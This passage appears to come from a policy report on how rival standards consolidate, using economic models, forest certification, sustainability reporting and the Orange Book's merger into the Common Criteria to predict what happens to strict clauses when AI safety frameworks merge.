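By this logic, a developer that customers distrust may accept a stricter framework than a trusted developer would. But this depends on customers knowing how strict each certifier is and caring about it. If a law, a purchasing questionnaire or a crosswalk gives every certificate equal credit, a strict certificate is no more persuasive than a lenient one, and both developers will go to the most lenient certifier they can find. Even when customers pay attention, moderately strict certifiers may attract few developers. In a related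 model in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi find that a seller picks either the toughest or the softest test available.

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, giving one point each for being a special-interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and having started after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body demanded, such as free patent licences and binding dispute settlement. Friendlier bodies tended to demand fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53.

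This supports the theory, within limits. The sample includes only bodies that had survived, the scores weight each item equally because there was no better basis for weighting them, and cheap patent licences are very different from safety limits. The pattern was also clearer in fields where many bodies competed. With few competitors, the theory makes no firm prediction, because a tough body may have to ask for little to attract strong sponsors. AI safety has only a handful of widely used frameworks, so forum shopping there may work quite differently.

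### Strict and lax labels side by side

Certifiers in Lerner and Tirole's model have fixed attitudes, but the owner of a framework can tighten or loosen it in response to a rival. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models this for two eco-labels. A campaign group sets one standard to maximise total environmental improvement, and an industry association sets the other to maximise the industry's profit. Buyers pay more for greener products, and each firm compares that premium with its own cost of meeting each standard.

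In the worked example, a product that meets standard s earns a premium of ln(1 + s), and firms' costs per unit of improvement are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. Multiplying each standard by the share of firms that meet it gives the average improvement per firm.

| Labels on offer | Campaigners' standard (share of firms) | Industry's standard (share of firms) | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
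| Campaigners' only | 9.0 (15.6%) | none | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | none | 2.16 (43.2%) | 0.94 |
| Both | 9.0 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 1.40 |

When both labels exist, the firms that can improve most cheaply take the campaigners' stricter one. The association is left with firms that find improvement harder, so it loosens its standard to suit them. About half of all firms hold a label, compared with 16% when only the campaigners offered one, but the average improvement is exactly the same. The averages are equal because this example spreads costs evenly across firms. Fischer and Lyon find that with other cost patterns, two labels can achieve less improvement than the campaigners' label alone.

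The table shows that judging consolidation by comparing texts can be misleading. If the strict label disappears, the association tightens its own standard from 1.53 to 2.16, so the surviving text looks better than before. But average improvement falls by a third because nobody meets the standard of 9 any more.

Real labels fit the basic contrast. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*, an analysis of 51 agricultural eco-labels, found that industry-sponsored ones had less stringent requirements and provided fewer public benefits. Campaign groups may also respond to competition. In the model in *Inefficient NGO labels*, an established group may narrow what its label covers to keep rivals out. An AI safety framework could therefore keep a demanding clause on cyberattacks, for example, but drop all its requirements on another risk.

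A merged framework could also have levels, like silver, gold and platinum, so that strict requirements survive at the top without driving everyone else away. But *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019) finds that a sponsor without rivals prefers a single pass-or-fail level when enough producers can improve quality cheaply. Levels help only if the higher ones bring a better price, easier access to customers or lighter regulation.

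### Rewarding the work an auditor can see

A strict clause that survives negotiation and finds willing adopters may still do little good if auditors can check only part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewarding one task discourages work on other tasks that compete for the same time. Paying teachers by their students' test scores, for example, encourages them to teach the tested skills but leaves less time for curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

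In their model, a worker divides effort among tasks and an employer pays according to imperfect measures of the results. Suppose the employer can measure one task exactly and another not at all. The best reward for an extra hour of the measurable task is then

B₁ − d × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measurable and the unmeasurable task, and d is the number of unmeasurable hours that each measurable hour displaces. If B₁ is 2, B₂ is 4 and d is one half, the best reward is zero, even though the work is useful and the measurement is perfect. But tasks can also help each other. If keeping good test logs makes it easier to investigate a model's odd behaviour, d is negative and the logs deserve a reward above their own value.

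Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 covers the case where the unmeasurable task is essential, so the job is worthless without it. The employer should then pay a fixed wage with no performance incentive. The worker will still do some of both tasks, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people put in a certain amount of effort unprompted. Without that assumption, the argument for a fixed wage fails.

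The effect of a safety audit also depends on how much effort a company makes unprompted. Suppose an hour of checkable work, such as running a listed test, yields 2 units of safety, and an hour of uncheckable work, such as looking for dangers that nobody has listed, yields 4. A careful company that splits ten hours evenly between the two produces 30 units. If an audit rewards only checkable work and the company moves all its time there, it produces 20. A careless company that splits four hours evenly produces 12 units without the audit. If the audit pushes it to do ten hours of checkable work, it produces 20.

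| | No audit | Certificate needs 8 checkable hours | Certificate needs 10 checkable hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company (ten hours available) | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Careless company (four hours unprompted) | 12 | 16 | 20 |

A pass-or-fail certificate does less damage than a reward for every checkable hour, because a company that has passed can spend its remaining time as it likes. But a certificate that requires ten such hours raises total safety only if more than five in nine companies were careless beforehand. The same clause could therefore do good across thousands of ordinary businesses and harm at a few conscientious laboratories.

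Separating the tasks can reduce the damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could similarly keep its compliance staff and its open-ended safety researchers on separate budgets, so that preparing for an audit does not take time from the research.

The multitask model shows how audits can harm safety, but it does not show that auditable clauses will displace other clauses from a text. A well-informed employer in the model would instead reduce the rewards for measurable work. Displacement requires someone with different interests, such as an auditor who wants a verdict that will stand up in court or a regulator who has to show results by the end of the year.

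### Compliance that changes little

Sociologists have a different explanation for why formal requirements last. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt the structures that outsiders consider proper because this brings them legitimacy and resources. Organisations then connect those structures only loosely to daily work, so that they don't get in the way. On this account, a process clause could survive for decades because it reassures people, even if it doesn't make anything safer.

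Michael Power applied a similar idea to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of audits through British public life. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that auditors can examine. The subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects Power's suspicion that the result can be comforting without being very informative.

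Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between formal compliance and reality. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of it. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy prescribes, as when a developer promises monthly attempts to break its model's safeguards and never makes them. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does not achieve its intended result, as when the developer makes those attempts every month with attacks that no real criminal would use.

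An ordinary audit should catch a developer that skips its tests but pass one that runs useless tests, so Bromley and Powell expect the means–ends form to become more common as monitoring gets closer. In the example above, once the careful company has moved all ten hours to checkable work, its records match its practice perfectly, but it produces a third less safety than before.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer make the best case for process requirements in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe a technology if firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, or prescribe a result if it can measure that result at a reasonable cost. When firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, neither approach works well, and the regulator may do better to make firms analyse their own hazards, plan for them and follow the plan. Food-safety rules, for example,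 require a producer to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits there and monitor them.

Developers of advanced AI fit these conditions fairly well, because their systems and safeguards differ and nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer, which the company could not reliably measure, shows that a numerical limit can provide less protection than it appears to. Replacing such a limit with a duty to analyse the risk would count as a loss of substance in a comparison of texts, but the change might not make anyone less safe.

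Management-based regulation works only if someone outside the firm can tell a serious plan from a perfunctory one and make the firm carry it out. Otherwise it becomes the ritual that Power describes. The case for it also weakens as measurement improves, so a process clause that is sensible today could be an excuse in five years.

### What the histories should show

These models give fairly specific predictions about what happens when standards consolidate.

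| Expected pattern | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Texts that need everyone's consent lose more limits and stop conditions than texts that a majority or a single authority can approve | Strict clauses survive equally often under either rule |
| Negotiators move contested clauses into guidance, options or thresholds that each company sets for itself | Negotiators usually delete contested clauses outright |
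| Strict certifiers lose customers when a law or crosswalk gives every certificate equal credit | Companies keep paying for strict certificates that bring no extra credit |
| After a strict framework disappears, its laxer rival tightens somewhat but average practice gets worse | Average practice holds steady or improves |
| Audits help careless companies most, and improve measured results more than unmeasured ones | Careful companies gain as much, on both kinds of result |

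Substantive requirements are likely to survive where one party, such as a large buyer or a legislature, can impose them, or where a neutral body will impose its own text if the negotiators miss a deadline. They also need a test that tracks the danger well enough for an auditor to rely on. Without such a test, a limit on risk will tend to become a requirement to have a process for managing risk, whoever writes the text.

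Prior adoption should also help, because a company gives up little by agreeing to what it already does. If each of the six companies accepted a stop condition with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, its chance of unanimous approval would rise from 5% to 53%. Whether companies adopt a clause before the standards merge could therefore matter a great deal. A strict clause that most companies already follow has a fair chance of surviving the merger, while one found only in the most cautious company's policy has almost none.

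## Histories of standards contests outside security

The economic models predict that strict clauses tend to soften when rivals negotiate, and that a standard can win without being better. Past contests offer a first check on both. The famous ones were over technology, where products built to different standards may not work together. Contests over conduct, such as how to log a forest or what to tell investors about pollution, are more like those over AI safety frameworks, because companies often have reason to prefer the weaker rule.

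### Modems, networks and video recorders

In 1997, modem makers began selling two incompatible designs that nearly doubled the download speed of a telephone connection, to about 56 kilobits per second. US Robotics sold one, X2, while Rockwell and Lucent backed the other, K56flex. The market did not quickly settle on one design, even though a household got the faster speed only if its internet provider had installed the same design as its modem. In *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (2006), Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman found that providers were less likely to adopt a design if more of their competitors had adopted it. They suggest that providers wanted to stand out, since the only provider in town with K56flex would face less competition for customers who owned that kind of modem.

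The split lasted about a year. In February 1998 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, agreed on a common standard, V.90, that borrowed from both designs. Many owners could convert their modems with a software update, and V.90 remained the usual standard until broadband replaced dial-up. Neither camp won outright, and users lost little except time. *Coordination costs and standard setting* concludes that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, and instead examines how market events and the ITU negotiations influenced each other.

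AI developers might also choose different frameworks to stand out, which would keep several in use. The modem compromise was easy because both designs served the same purpose and anyone could measure the speed. It is much harder to find a compromise between a framework that requires a developer to halt and one that doesn't.

The ITU's intervention worked, but official backing doesn't guarantee success. In the late 1970s, computer industry representatives began planning Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of standards for computer networks. Russell writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013) that the internet as we know it would not exist if the plan had worked. European governments supported OSI, and from 1990 US federal agencies were supposed to specify it when they bought network equipment. Its rival was TCP/IP, which the US Defense Department had funded and had used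 on its research network since 1983. TCP/IP won, and the internet still runs on it. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

Accounts differ on why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI. Russell, who returned to the subject in *Open Standards and the Digital Age* (2014), puts much of the blame on OSI's slow and political committees. Chiappa (2013), replying on an internet history mailing list, found this account largely accurate but thought it gave the committees too much weight. Chiappa thought TCP/IP's head start in deployment was "really a Big Deal" because of network effects.

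OSI had one more chance in 1992, when internet engineers were looking for a way to avoid running out of addresses. The internet's senior architecture board picked OSI's packet protocol, CLNP, and the engineers revolted. Crocker (2013), who was then on the steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls Russell's version of this episode a "gross mischaracterization". Crocker thought CLNP had a reasonable chance until the board selected it before the engineers had finished comparing the options. If that is right, an authority can ruin a proposal's chances by imposing it too early.

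The loss of OSI's addressing caused problems later. OSI addresses could be up to 20 bytes long, while the internet's had only four, enough for about 4.3 billion addresses. The internet eventually needed a new version with 16-byte addresses, and networks are still moving to it decades later. Some parts of OSI survived. Websites still prove their identity with certificates in a format called X.509, which came out of OSI-era work on directories. So a clause in a losing AI framework might also survive if it is useful alone and others can copy it without adopting the rest.

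Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC launched the rival VHS format a year later. Early VHS tapes could record two hours, enough for a film, while Betamax tapes could record only one. JVC also licensed its design widely. More manufacturers adopted VHS, and more films became available to rent on it. Sony began making VHS machines in 1988, and VHS dominated until DVDs replaced it in the early 2000s. Betamax's admirers say its picture was sharper, but most buyers still got what they wanted if they cared more about recording a whole film.

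### What would prove harmful lock-in

The dispute about the QWERTY keyboard is also over whether the winner was really worse. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that a layout from the 1870s became permanent once typists learned to touch-type on it. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Retraining people was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David thought the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. His evidence was a US Navy test from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

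Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They criticised the design of the Navy test and Dvorak's apparent involvement in it, and gave more weight to Earle Strong's 1950s study for the US General Services Administration. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, a background article, Strong first retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave equally skilled typists extra QWERTY training while the Dvorak group kept practising. Dvorak showed no advantage in typing or training speed.

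The second group is needed to separate the effect of the new layout from the effect of practice. Suppose a typist works 2,000 hours a year and becomes 5% faster after switching. That saves about 100 hours a year, so the typist would recover 100 hours of retraining in about a year. But if the same practice on QWERTY would also make the typist 5% faster, the new layout has contributed nothing to the gain.

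David had a different idea of what needed to be proved than Liebowitz and Margolis did, so better typing experiments would not have settled the whole argument. David focused on the historical process, in which an early accident had affected a later outcome that nobody could escape by acting alone. He later stressed that a process can depend on its history without leading to a bad result. Liebowitz and Margolis required more before calling lock-in a market failure. A better alternative must have existed, people at the time must have been able to know it was better, and they must have had a feasible way to adopt it that was worth the cost.

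Laboratory evidence has favoured the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post that takes their side, quotes a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for groups that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But a laboratory can't easily reproduce decades of training and contracts, so the result is stronger evidence against quick, accidental lock-in than against lock-in that develops slowly.

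Liebowitz and Margolis's test could show few AI safety frameworks to be harmful, because it requires measuring how much harm a rejected framework would have prevented. Their keyboard example also differs from AI safety in who bears the loss. The employer who chose the keyboard bears the loss from slow typing, while much of the harm from an unsafe AI system falls on people who did not choose it.

### Forest certification and the kinds of strictness

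Forest certification is a much closer parallel to AI safety. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. A year later, environmental groups, retailers and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies that wood comes from well-managed forests. *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) reports that the FSC's environmental, social and economic chambers have equal votes and that major decisions need a supermajority. Each chamber is divided equally between rich and poor countries. Independent auditors assess each forest every five years and make smaller checks annually.

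Industry responded with its own schemes. The American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), and Canada's pulp and paper association contributed to a Canadian standard. Both schemes followed the flexible, process-oriented approach of ISO's management standards, while FSC set more prescriptive rules about what happens in the forest.

*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compared the contest between the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and rival forestry standards in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. FSC tended to do better where producers depended on foreign customers whom campaigners could reach, and where the industry consisted of a few large companies. Small landowners with strong associations were harder to persuade. FSC's success therefore depended only partly on how strict its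 standard was, and pressure from buyers helped it most.

JD Irving, a family-owned Canadian firm, faced two regional versions of FSC. It announced FSC certificates in New Brunswick in 1998 and in Maine in 2000, but later withdrew from FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces while staying in the US Northeast, although the forests were similar. Lawson and Cashore, in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, trace the difference to older political disputes. In the Northeast, companies and environmental groups had some experience working together and negotiated informally. In the Maritimes, groups that felt governments had ignored them for decades over pesticide spraying brought that conflict into the FSC talks. The two regions ended up with very different standards, and Irving felt excluded from writing the Canadian one.

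Most large forestry companies in the Maritimes became certified under ISO 14001 instead. ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard of the same general type as ISO/IEC 42001, and it contains no rules about forestry. A process standard prevailed over a substantive one among these companies, partly because the substantive standard's negotiators could not keep its most willing large adopter.

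Competition seemed to make some of the industry's forest certification schemes stricter. Overdevest's *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) calls this ratcheting. Campaigners published comparisons that embarrassed the weaker schemes, which then raised their standards to keep their customers. Overdevest and Zeitlin call the mechanism "benchmarking for equivalence", in which retailers, government purchasers and industry associations compared the schemes to judge whether they were good enough to count as equals. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) turned many of its flexible rules into systematic ones and introduced third-party certification. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) also changed, making some principles more acceptable to industry and certification cheaper and more practical. Overdevest and Zeitlin think that without public comparison, the schemes could easily have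 competed by lowering their standards instead.

A crosswalk can therefore have the opposite effect of what critics fear, if buyers refuse to accept a match until the weaker scheme improves. This requires buyers who care and campaigners who read the texts. A crosswalk that a regulator accepts automatically would create no such pressure to improve.

It also matters which requirements rose. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) found that scholars who disagreed about whether standards ratchet up were often measuring different things. They distinguished the topics a standard covers (its scope), how far it makes specific actions mandatory (its prescriptiveness), and the level of performance it demands. They then compared the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC) US standard with that of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) on 48 social and environmental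 issues from 2008 to 2016.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) covered similar topics, and their scope barely changed. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC did so faster, so the gap between them widened, and some of the differences in their requirements were large. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them.

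| Issue | FSC in the US | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples' rights | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | A written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect rights |
| Old-growth forest | Map it and normally keep it as conservation forest | Support and take part in conservation programmes |
| Converting forest to other uses | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | No specific policy |
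| Workplace safety | Post guidelines, put safety in contracts, keep records | A written commitment to obey federal rules, plus training |

Comparing topics alone would have made these programmes look much alike. *Setting the Bar* (McDermott, Cashore and Kanowski, 2009) similarly criticises forest policy research for comparing broad goals and overlooking the specific settings that determine how hard those goals are to meet. The same caution applies to any claim that two AI frameworks "both cover" dangerous capabilities. The workplace safety row also shows that a stricter framework can rely on paperwork for some topics.

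Some of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative's (SFI) requirements were easier to audit than those of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). SFI's *Comparing SFI and FSC Certification Standards* points to its requirement to replant within two planting seasons of a final harvest, or to regrow the forest naturally within five. FSC requires regeneration in a "timely fashion", to conditions at least as natural as before the harvest. This sets a higher standard for the regrown forest, but auditors need more judgement to apply it than to check SFI's deadline. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that favours FSC, points instead to FSC's requirement that owners maintain their stock of timber over time, which SFI lacks.

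It is less clear how much this judgement matters in practice. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S* reports interviews with nearly two dozen forest owners, managers and auditors, who had found some criteria ambiguous, particularly FSC's, and had learned that owners have wide latitude in writing management plans that conform. Judge-Lord and colleagues did not examine the rigour of audits, so their finding that FSC's text is more prescriptive does not establish that its certified forests are better managed.

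Canadian mining offers a starker example of easy requirements replacing costly ones. *Inside the Velvet Glove* followed Towards Sustainable Mining, an industry programme whose members began to benefit less from taking part. To keep them from leaving, the programme loosened requirements that were expensive to comply with, which the paper calls "hollowing", and tightened those that were cheap, which it calls "fortifying". The programme survived and became stricter in some respects, but the changes could make it less able to deal with the problems it was meant to address. The risk of losing members was enough to prompt these changes, without a rival standard or a merger.

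Forest certification never consolidated. FSC and SFI still operate side by side after about thirty years, and an international umbrella scheme endorses SFI. Companies that dislike FSC's costlier rules can stay certified without accepting them, which may be why FSC has been able to keep those rules in its written standard.

### The merger of sustainability reporting

Sustainability reporting standards consolidated quickly. By 2020, companies could follow several voluntary frameworks for reporting on climate and other environmental or social matters, and investors complained that the reports were hard to compare. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards many countries already use, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB absorbed two other standard-setters and issued its first standards in June 2023, IFRS S1 on general sustainability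 reporting and IFRS S2 on climate.

The world's financial regulators set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015, and its recommendations survived the merger almost intact. S2 keeps all four of their headings (governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets) and makes several of the duties firmer. For example, TCFD gave companies more freedom over whether to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, while S2 requires this when the information is material, after a one-year grace period. Before the merger, more than 1,000 companies and investors supported TCFD, and several governments had started to write it into law. Its survival fits the idea that prior adoption helps a clause survive.

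The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote separate metrics for 77 industries, such as water use for drinks companies. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) proposed making the climate-related industry metrics compulsory in the first draft of its climate standard. After objections, it made them guidance in the final version. Companies must refer to SASB's standards and consider whether they apply, but may conclude that they don't.

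| Earlier framework | What the ISSB kept | Force in the new text |
|---|---|---|
| TCFD | All four headings and most of the detail | Firmer: "shall" in place of recommendations |
| SASB | Metrics for 77 industries | A duty to consider them, with no duty to use each metric |
| Global Reporting Initiative | Nothing wholesale; it stayed independent | Effects on the world count if they could matter to investors |

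SASB's metrics were voluntary before the merger, so a duty to consider them is slightly stronger than the original arrangement and weaker only than the draft. Still, the change from the draft matches the prediction that negotiators move contested clauses into guidance more often than they delete them.

The largest omission concerns whom the reports are for. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the oldest of the major frameworks, asks companies to report their significant effects on people and the environment. The ISSB asks for information that could reasonably be expected to influence investors and lenders. If a factory pollutes a river and makes people downstream seriously ill, the company should report the harm under GRI even if it will never cost the company anything. Under the ISSB's test, the company has to report it only if fines, lawsuits or lost customers could affect its prospects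 enough to matter to investors. An AI safety report written to the investors' test could similarly leave out a danger that nobody could sue over.

Even S2's strictest clauses require only disclosure. A company must report any climate target it has set, but S2 does not require it to set one or to reduce its emissions. TCFD and SASB had no emission limits either, so the merger had none to remove. Counting only the surviving clauses would make the merger look like a success without showing whether any company had changed its behavior.

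The wider test, "double materiality", survived in European law, but for fewer companies. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, requires companies to report both how sustainability issues affect them and how their business affects the world. It would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cuts, citing the burden on business, and in December 2025 EU legislators agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The Commission had estimated that its own proposal, which exempted fewer companies, would remove about 80% of those covered.

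The EU's technical adviser on reporting also proposed cutting the compulsory data points by 61%. Legislators kept double materiality but dropped a plan to require more demanding audits. They also removed a related law's requirement that large companies adopt climate transition plans, one of the few clauses that went beyond reporting. That requirement lasted less than two years after its adoption, and companies never had to comply with it. A legislature can impose a strict rule that an industry would have vetoed, but it can also withdraw the rule before anyone finds out whether it works.

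### How far the cases can be trusted

Historians choose contests that make good stories, so published cases are a biased sample. Suppose 20 of 100 contests left users with an inferior standard. If historians write up half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, ten of the 18 published cases will be failures, and the failure rate will look like 56% instead of 20%. Historians are least likely to write about quiet mergers, in which a committee drops a clause and nobody complains, though these may be the most common way for a safety requirement to disappear.

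Scholars of sustainability standards have a similar problem. Fransen and Conzelmann (2018) note in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards?* that research on why some industries have many competing regulators has mostly relied on single cases or single explanations. With one case, a buyer's influence, a government threat and an early start can all fit the outcome equally well, as in Russell and Chiappa's argument over TCP/IP.

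Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. OSI shows that government backing does not always prevail, and 56K modems show that network effects do not always tip a market toward one standard. FSC added costly, substantive rules while competing with a less demanding rival, so competition does not always remove such rules. None of these cases shows how often strict requirements survive.

Comparisons within a case are more informative. Irving's two decisions were made by the same company, and Judge-Lord and colleagues fixed a list of 48 issues in advance, so they could not pick only the clauses that suited a theory. Researchers could apply that method to AI frameworks by scoring each issue before and after a merger, though the scores would measure only the text. Almost three decades after the forestry contest began, Kadam (2022) wrote in *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends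 and Impacts of Forest Certification* that it was not yet clear whether the different standards were having any effect on environmental outcomes.

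## The merger of government security criteria into the Common Criteria

Unlike forestry's rival schemes, governments' criteria for judging the security of computer products merged. During the 1990s the United States, Canada and four European countries combined theirs into one international standard, the Common Criteria. This is the closest precedent for merging national AI safety criteria, because computer systems were too complex for anyone to measure their security directly and companies that sold in several countries wanted a single evaluation. The merger weakened or removed two features of the American criteria that most AI frameworks lack: fixed technical requirements, and government staff who tested products against them.

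### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US armed forces wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), the Defense Department first paid for research prototypes, then decided in the late 1970s to publish criteria for commercial products. These came out in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a military standard two years later.

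Each class in the Orange Book fixed both a system's functions, such as checking passwords, and its assurance, the evidence that it performed them correctly, so a maker could not pick one without the other.

| Class | Main functions added | Main assurance added |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed the other classes | None |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | Tests of the security functions |
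| C2 | Individual accountability and an audit log | Further tests |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret", with access rules that users cannot override | A model of the security policy, which may be informal |
| B2 | Labels on all resources, separate operator and administrator roles | A formal policy model and a search for covert channels |
| B3 | Alarms for likely violations, secure recovery after a crash | A core small enough to analyse, with no design flaws found in testing |
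| A1 | None beyond B3 | A formal specification of the design, checked against the policy model |

A covert channel is a hidden route by which one program can leak data to another, for example by varying how heavily it uses the disk. The Department's guideline treated a rate above 100 bits per second as high and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Testing also had numerical minimums. For class A1, the team had to devise 25 attacks of its own, and each member had to spend 50 hours at the machine. For the C classes, the minimums were five attacks and 20 hours. The testers worked for a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) and could read the product's source code.

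Class A1 required a maker to write the security policy as a mathematical model and prove it consistent with its own axioms. The maker then had to write a formal specification of the design and show that it matched the model, using formal techniques where tools existed. An informal argument was enough to link the specification to the actual code, so the formal proof covered only the design. Drafts of the criteria had included a class A2, with proof down to the source code, but the final version reduced it to a speculative section. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) also note in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that some programs needed exemptions from the rules and that eliminating every covert channel was not feasible.

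### Few buyers for the strictest classes

The Orange Book's backers expected vendors to begin at C2 and move up, but most never moved up. Lipner's yearly counts add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some for new versions of the same product. Of these, 61 were at B1 or below and 15 were at B2 or above, including four at A1.

Lipner attributes this mainly to weak demand. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave away an operating system it had built for B2. Commercial customers had little use for labels designed for military secrets. Even in a military email experiment, a system built on the same rules proved almost unusable.

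The government then lowered its own demands. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so agencies could comply by buying products already on sale. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of the C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". The strict classes had thus nearly vanished from the market before the international merger, so anyone who compared only the old and new texts would wrongly blame the merger for their loss.

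Fixed criteria didn't prevent arguments or paperwork either. One draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the final version left them out, and evaluators supplied their own interpretations. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents even for class C2, and vendors hired contractors to write documents mainly for the evaluation. Lipner worked for Digital and later for Microsoft, so his account gives a vendor's view of the evaluators. The evaluation counts do support his claim about demand.

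### Europe separates functions from assurance

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom harmonised their own criteria as the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. The four governments said that industry did not want different criteria in different countries, and they hoped eventually to accept one another's evaluation results.

ITSEC rated functions and assurance separately. The sponsor of an evaluation, usually the maker, wrote a "security target" that set out the product's functions and the threats it should resist. Evaluators checked the product against that target at one of six assurance levels, E1 to E6. Sponsors could use one of ten example sets of functions, five of which followed Orange Book classes, or write their own. The example sets alone allowed 60 combinations of functions and assurance, compared with the Orange Book's six passing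 classes. A maker could therefore have strong functions checked lightly or very limited functions checked rigorously.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) compared criteria that bundle security functions with criteria that don't. Bundles show inexperienced buyers which functions belong together. Without them, a maker could offer sophisticated access controls but no audit log, which might leave the whole system insecure. But a product gets no credit for features outside the bundle. The Orange Book focused on secrecy and did too little to address unauthorised changes to data, which a bank may fear more than leaks. The council wanted a broader set of principles, starting from the Orange Book's classes C2 and B1.

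Canada also rated functions separately from assurance in its 1993 criteria. In the United States, NIST and the NSA released a draft of the *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security* in December 1992 as a planned replacement for the Orange Book. In it they developed the "protection profile", a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. A profile could again bundle functions and assurance sensibly, without imposing the same bundle on every product. The agencies never finished the draft, because they joined Canada and the Europeans in writing a common text.

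### What the Common Criteria kept

The first full version of the Common Criteria appeared in 1996, and ISO adopted the standard as ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. It is largely a catalogue. The maker of a firewall, for example, picks functions from it and writes a security target, which may but need not follow a protection profile. The maker also chooses one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) and hires an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product. A government body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

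| Level | Official description | Rough Orange Book counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | C1 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | C2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | B1 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | B2 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | B3 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A1 |

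The levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory checked the maker's claims, so a product with few security functions can have a higher level than one with many. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes the development process as the standard's primary focus, on the assumption that a correct process will most likely produce a secure product.

| Feature | Orange Book (1985) | ITSEC (1991) | Common Criteria before 2014 |
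|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions | Compulsory in each class | Ten optional examples | Optional protection profiles |
| Formal methods | Policy model from B2, design at A1 | Upper levels only | Upper levels only, outside mutual recognition |
| Vendor-written targets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual recognition | None | A long-term aim | Up to EAL4 |
| Who evaluates | Government staff | Independent evaluators | Accredited laboratories that vendors pay |

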